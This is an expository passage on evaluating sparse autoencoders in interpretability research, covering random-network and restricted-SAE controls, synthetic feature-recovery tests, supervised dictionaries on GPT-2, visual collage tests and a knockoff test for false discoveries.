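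A random network still gives each word its own fixed embedding, and the layers above preserve some of that structure, which may explain the control result. An atom that responds to a single word is easy to describe and may even be a correct feature of the random network's activations. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each unit responded to, and found that units became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained networks but not of random ones.

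The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that SAEs have found features the network *learned*, but it does not show that SAEs invent features. A measure of how abstract the units are can distinguish trained networks from random ones. The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones.

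### Autoencoders that can hardly learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B with three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random atoms. The second had a fixed random encoder, and training could change only the thresholds and decoder. In the third, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

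| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when units fire, and units with random atoms can still fire on recognisable inputs if the encoder is trained. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the atoms point in the right directions.

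The third version is less random than it sounds, because an atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6 without breaking the rule. With 73,728 random atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest atom to any given feature starts at a cosine of about 0.09 and can reach about 0.67. The third version's good results are therefore compatible with substantial learning. Still, these four scores are not proof of recovery, since SAEs that could not have found accurate atoms did almost as well.

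Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test that was much harder than most, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at once. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its atoms. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same kind of data, so the activations contained enough information and the other training methods caused the failure.

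When the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE could miss most of the features and still reconstruct the data fairly well.

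### Tasks with known variables

On a narrow task, a researcher may know some of the variables a network has to represent, even if she does not know the directions it uses for them. Makelov and colleagues used this idea in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) to study GPT-2 small on the two-name task that Dhor and Chen also used. The variables include the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names first appear.

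The researchers wrote the prompts, so they knew the value of each variable in every prompt and could use these labels to build a dictionary. For each value of a variable, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. If activations are sums of directions and the variables are independent across prompts, the contributions of the other variables cancel, and the difference is the direction for that value. This supervised dictionary approximated the activations well, and using it to edit activations changed the model's answers as intended.

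SAEs trained on the same model also had interpretable units for the task, but they gave less control over the answers. Their two main faults were that a variable with a slightly larger effect on the activation sometimes hid another that mattered to the output, and that the SAEs sometimes spread a two-valued variable over many units.

The supervised dictionary worked, so the model did have usable linear directions for the variables, and a lack of them cannot explain the SAEs' weaker control. But the test covers only one task and only the variables that the researchers thought of, and success on it would not be evidence about the thousands of other atoms.

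Fel and colleagues built a visual test of the same kind. They made collages of four objects, passed them through image models, and checked whether some atom's coefficient predicted whether a given object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE averaged 94% to 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Each data set had only 9 to 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The dictionaries had as many atoms as there were kinds of object, far fewer than the activation has dimensions, so success here is weak evidence about overcomplete dictionaries.

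They also compared atoms with the final-layer weights of image classifiers, directions the network certainly uses. In ConvNeXt, with 32,000 atoms, the average cosine between a class's weights and the nearest atom was 0.17 for TopK and up to 0.56 for the archetypal SAE. But these weights work as linear probes, and the best probe for a feature need not be parallel to its atom, so a low cosine does not prove that TopK missed the class.

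### Testing for false discoveries

A researcher who looks through thousands of units for ones related to, say, sentiment will find some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method for limiting such errors. For each unit, the method creates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other units but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives all the units and all the knockoffs. Each unit gets the score

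Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the unit and β̃ⱼ is its weight on the knockoff. A unit with no real connection to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 units in an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the knockoff method selected 129 units, each with a score of at least 0.158. The selection rule implies that the knockoff outscored the unit by at least that much in at most 11 cases.

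The method doesn't guarantee the target false discovery rate here, because it requires knockoffs that match the units' full joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, but SAE codes are never negative and mostly zero. Enkhbayar also overstates the result by calling the other 75% of units noise or spurious correlations. A unit for French text may be a good feature that has nothing to do with sentiment. The method can even reject units that do track sentiment, because it tests what each unit adds to all the others. If two units always fire together with equal strength, neither adds anything, and both would count as false discoveries if selected.

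If its assumptions hold, a knockoff test can rule out chance as the explanation for a link between a unit and a label. It cannot establish whether the unit's atom is one of the network's features. A merged atom, or even a random direction that happens to overlap with sentiment, could pass the test because its statistical link to the label is real.
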